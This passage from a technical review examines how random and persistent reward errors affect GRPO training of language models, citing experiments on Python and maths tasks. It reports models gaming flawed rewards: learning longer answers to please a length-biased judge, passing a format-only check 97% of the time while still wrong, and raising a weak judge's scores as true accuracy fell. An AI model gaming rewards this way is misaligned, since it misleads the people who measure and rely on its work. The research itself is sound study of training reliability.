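Consistent bias does not average out, and standardisation strengthens it where responses are otherwise equal. Suppose the judge adds 0.03 to the scores of longer responses, and half of each group is long. In the capital group, the long answers get an average advantage of about 0.6. In a group with a spread of 0.2, the same bias adds less than 0.1. The bias favours long answers to the capital question in every round, so the model will learn to write longer answers there. Not dividing by the spread reduces the effects of both bias and noise,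 but the bias still favours long answers.

### Experiments with random errors

Most experiments use a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is right. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, with three tests per problem and 16 responses per group. They reversed all of a group's test results with a chosen probability, and redrew this noise each time training returned to a problem. They then scored the model on 90 other problems with correct tests. The table gives the highest average score each setting reached, over three to six seeds.

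| Groups reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 90.0% | 89.4% | 89.6% | 88.0% | 81.7% | 59.9% |

The curve resembles the one Gao and colleagues found for DPO, nearly flat at first and steep near one half. Reversing a group changes the sign of every advantage, so at a reversal rate of p the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its clean value. The model started at 48.7% and improved even at a reversal rate of 50%, partly because the researchers never reversed a penalty for leaving out the code block. With 90 problems, small losses are hard to rule out. At a reversal rate of 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 1.2.

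The structure of the errors also seemed to matter. At an error rate of 10%, the best score over the standard training length was 89.1% with whole groups reversed, 86.4% with the results of individual responses reversed, and 85.4% with single test results reversed. A second model showed a similar difference, though several of these settings had only one or two seeds.

Groups of equally good responses may explain part of this. If all 16 programs fail every test, reversing every result in the group makes them all pass, and the advantages stay at zero. If each program's result instead has a 10% chance of being reversed, at least one program passes by mistake in 81% of such groups. When only one does, its advantage is 3.75, so training moves the model strongly towards a program that is no better than the rest.

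*Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies noisy verifiers with Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, using groups of eight responses and five runs per setting. According to Plesner and colleagues, it predicts that noise mainly slows learning, as long as the rewards stay informative on balance. This prediction fits the earlier DPO runs, in which flipped labels lowered the win rate about as much as shorter training did.

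Other researchers try to correct the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) trained models on mathematics with a verifier that passed 10% of wrong answers and failed 20% of right ones. One of its corrections replaces each reward with

(reward − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.2),

so a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. On average, right answers then get 1 and wrong ones get 0, much as rDPO recovers the clean loss. The paper reports that two corrected versions beat uncorrected training on Qwen and Llama models and came close to training with clean rewards, measured by the share of problems solved within eight attempts.

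However, this correction shifts and rescales every reward in the same way, and GRPO's standardisation removes any such change, so correcting the rewards before standardising them leaves the advantages unchanged. Any gain from this formula must therefore come from applying it elsewhere in the algorithm. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) focuses on Dr. GRPO, which keeps the scale of the rewards. The paper estimates the flip rates of ordinary reward models from held-out data.

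### Experiments with persistent errors

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares random reward errors with a reward that consistently measures the wrong thing. It reports training a model of about 1 billion parameters on GSM8K for 80 steps, with two seeds per setting. The untrained model solved 18.3% of the test problems, and training with an exact checker raised this to 44.4%. With 10% of rewards flipped at random, the two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, with no measurable loss. When the reward checked only the answer's format, the two runs reached 26.0% and 22.5%. The model learned to pass the format check 97% of the time, so it had almost no reward left to gain even though it still got most problems wrong.

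Plesner and colleagues saw a milder version when they replaced the tests with judge models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score later fell to 65.2%, even as the scores the judge gave rose. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect ones. Each judge was used in only one training run, so the exact gap is uncertain.

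A wrong answer key also causes the same scoring error each time a problem is used in training. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute earlier claims that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. They rechecked the data behind one such claim and found that at least 16% of the answers labelled incorrect were correct. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong keys. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, was 9% lower than with clean data and no better than with a reward for format alone. With 10% of the keys wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower than with clean data.

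The wrong keys were easy to learn because they came from the model's own mistakes. The model already tended to give those answers, so during training it earned much higher rewards on the wrong keys than on the right ones. A small loss at 10% therefore doesn't show that persistent errors are as harmless as random ones. Zhu and Kang also tested Dr. GRPO, DAPO and three other variants with half of the keys wrong. None did clearly better than GRPO, and all fell more than 3% short of clean data on MATH-500. Changing the division can't help much here, because the error is in what the verifier rewards, not in the scale of the updates.

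Natural errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, the set of database queries mentioned earlier, and corrected 372 of them by hand. Across five base models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Filtering by agreement between responses carries the same risk as the self-correcting losses for DPO. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) drop any response whose gradient points against the average gradient of its batch, assuming that most of the batch is helpful. A judge that favours length throughout the batch can make that assumption false.
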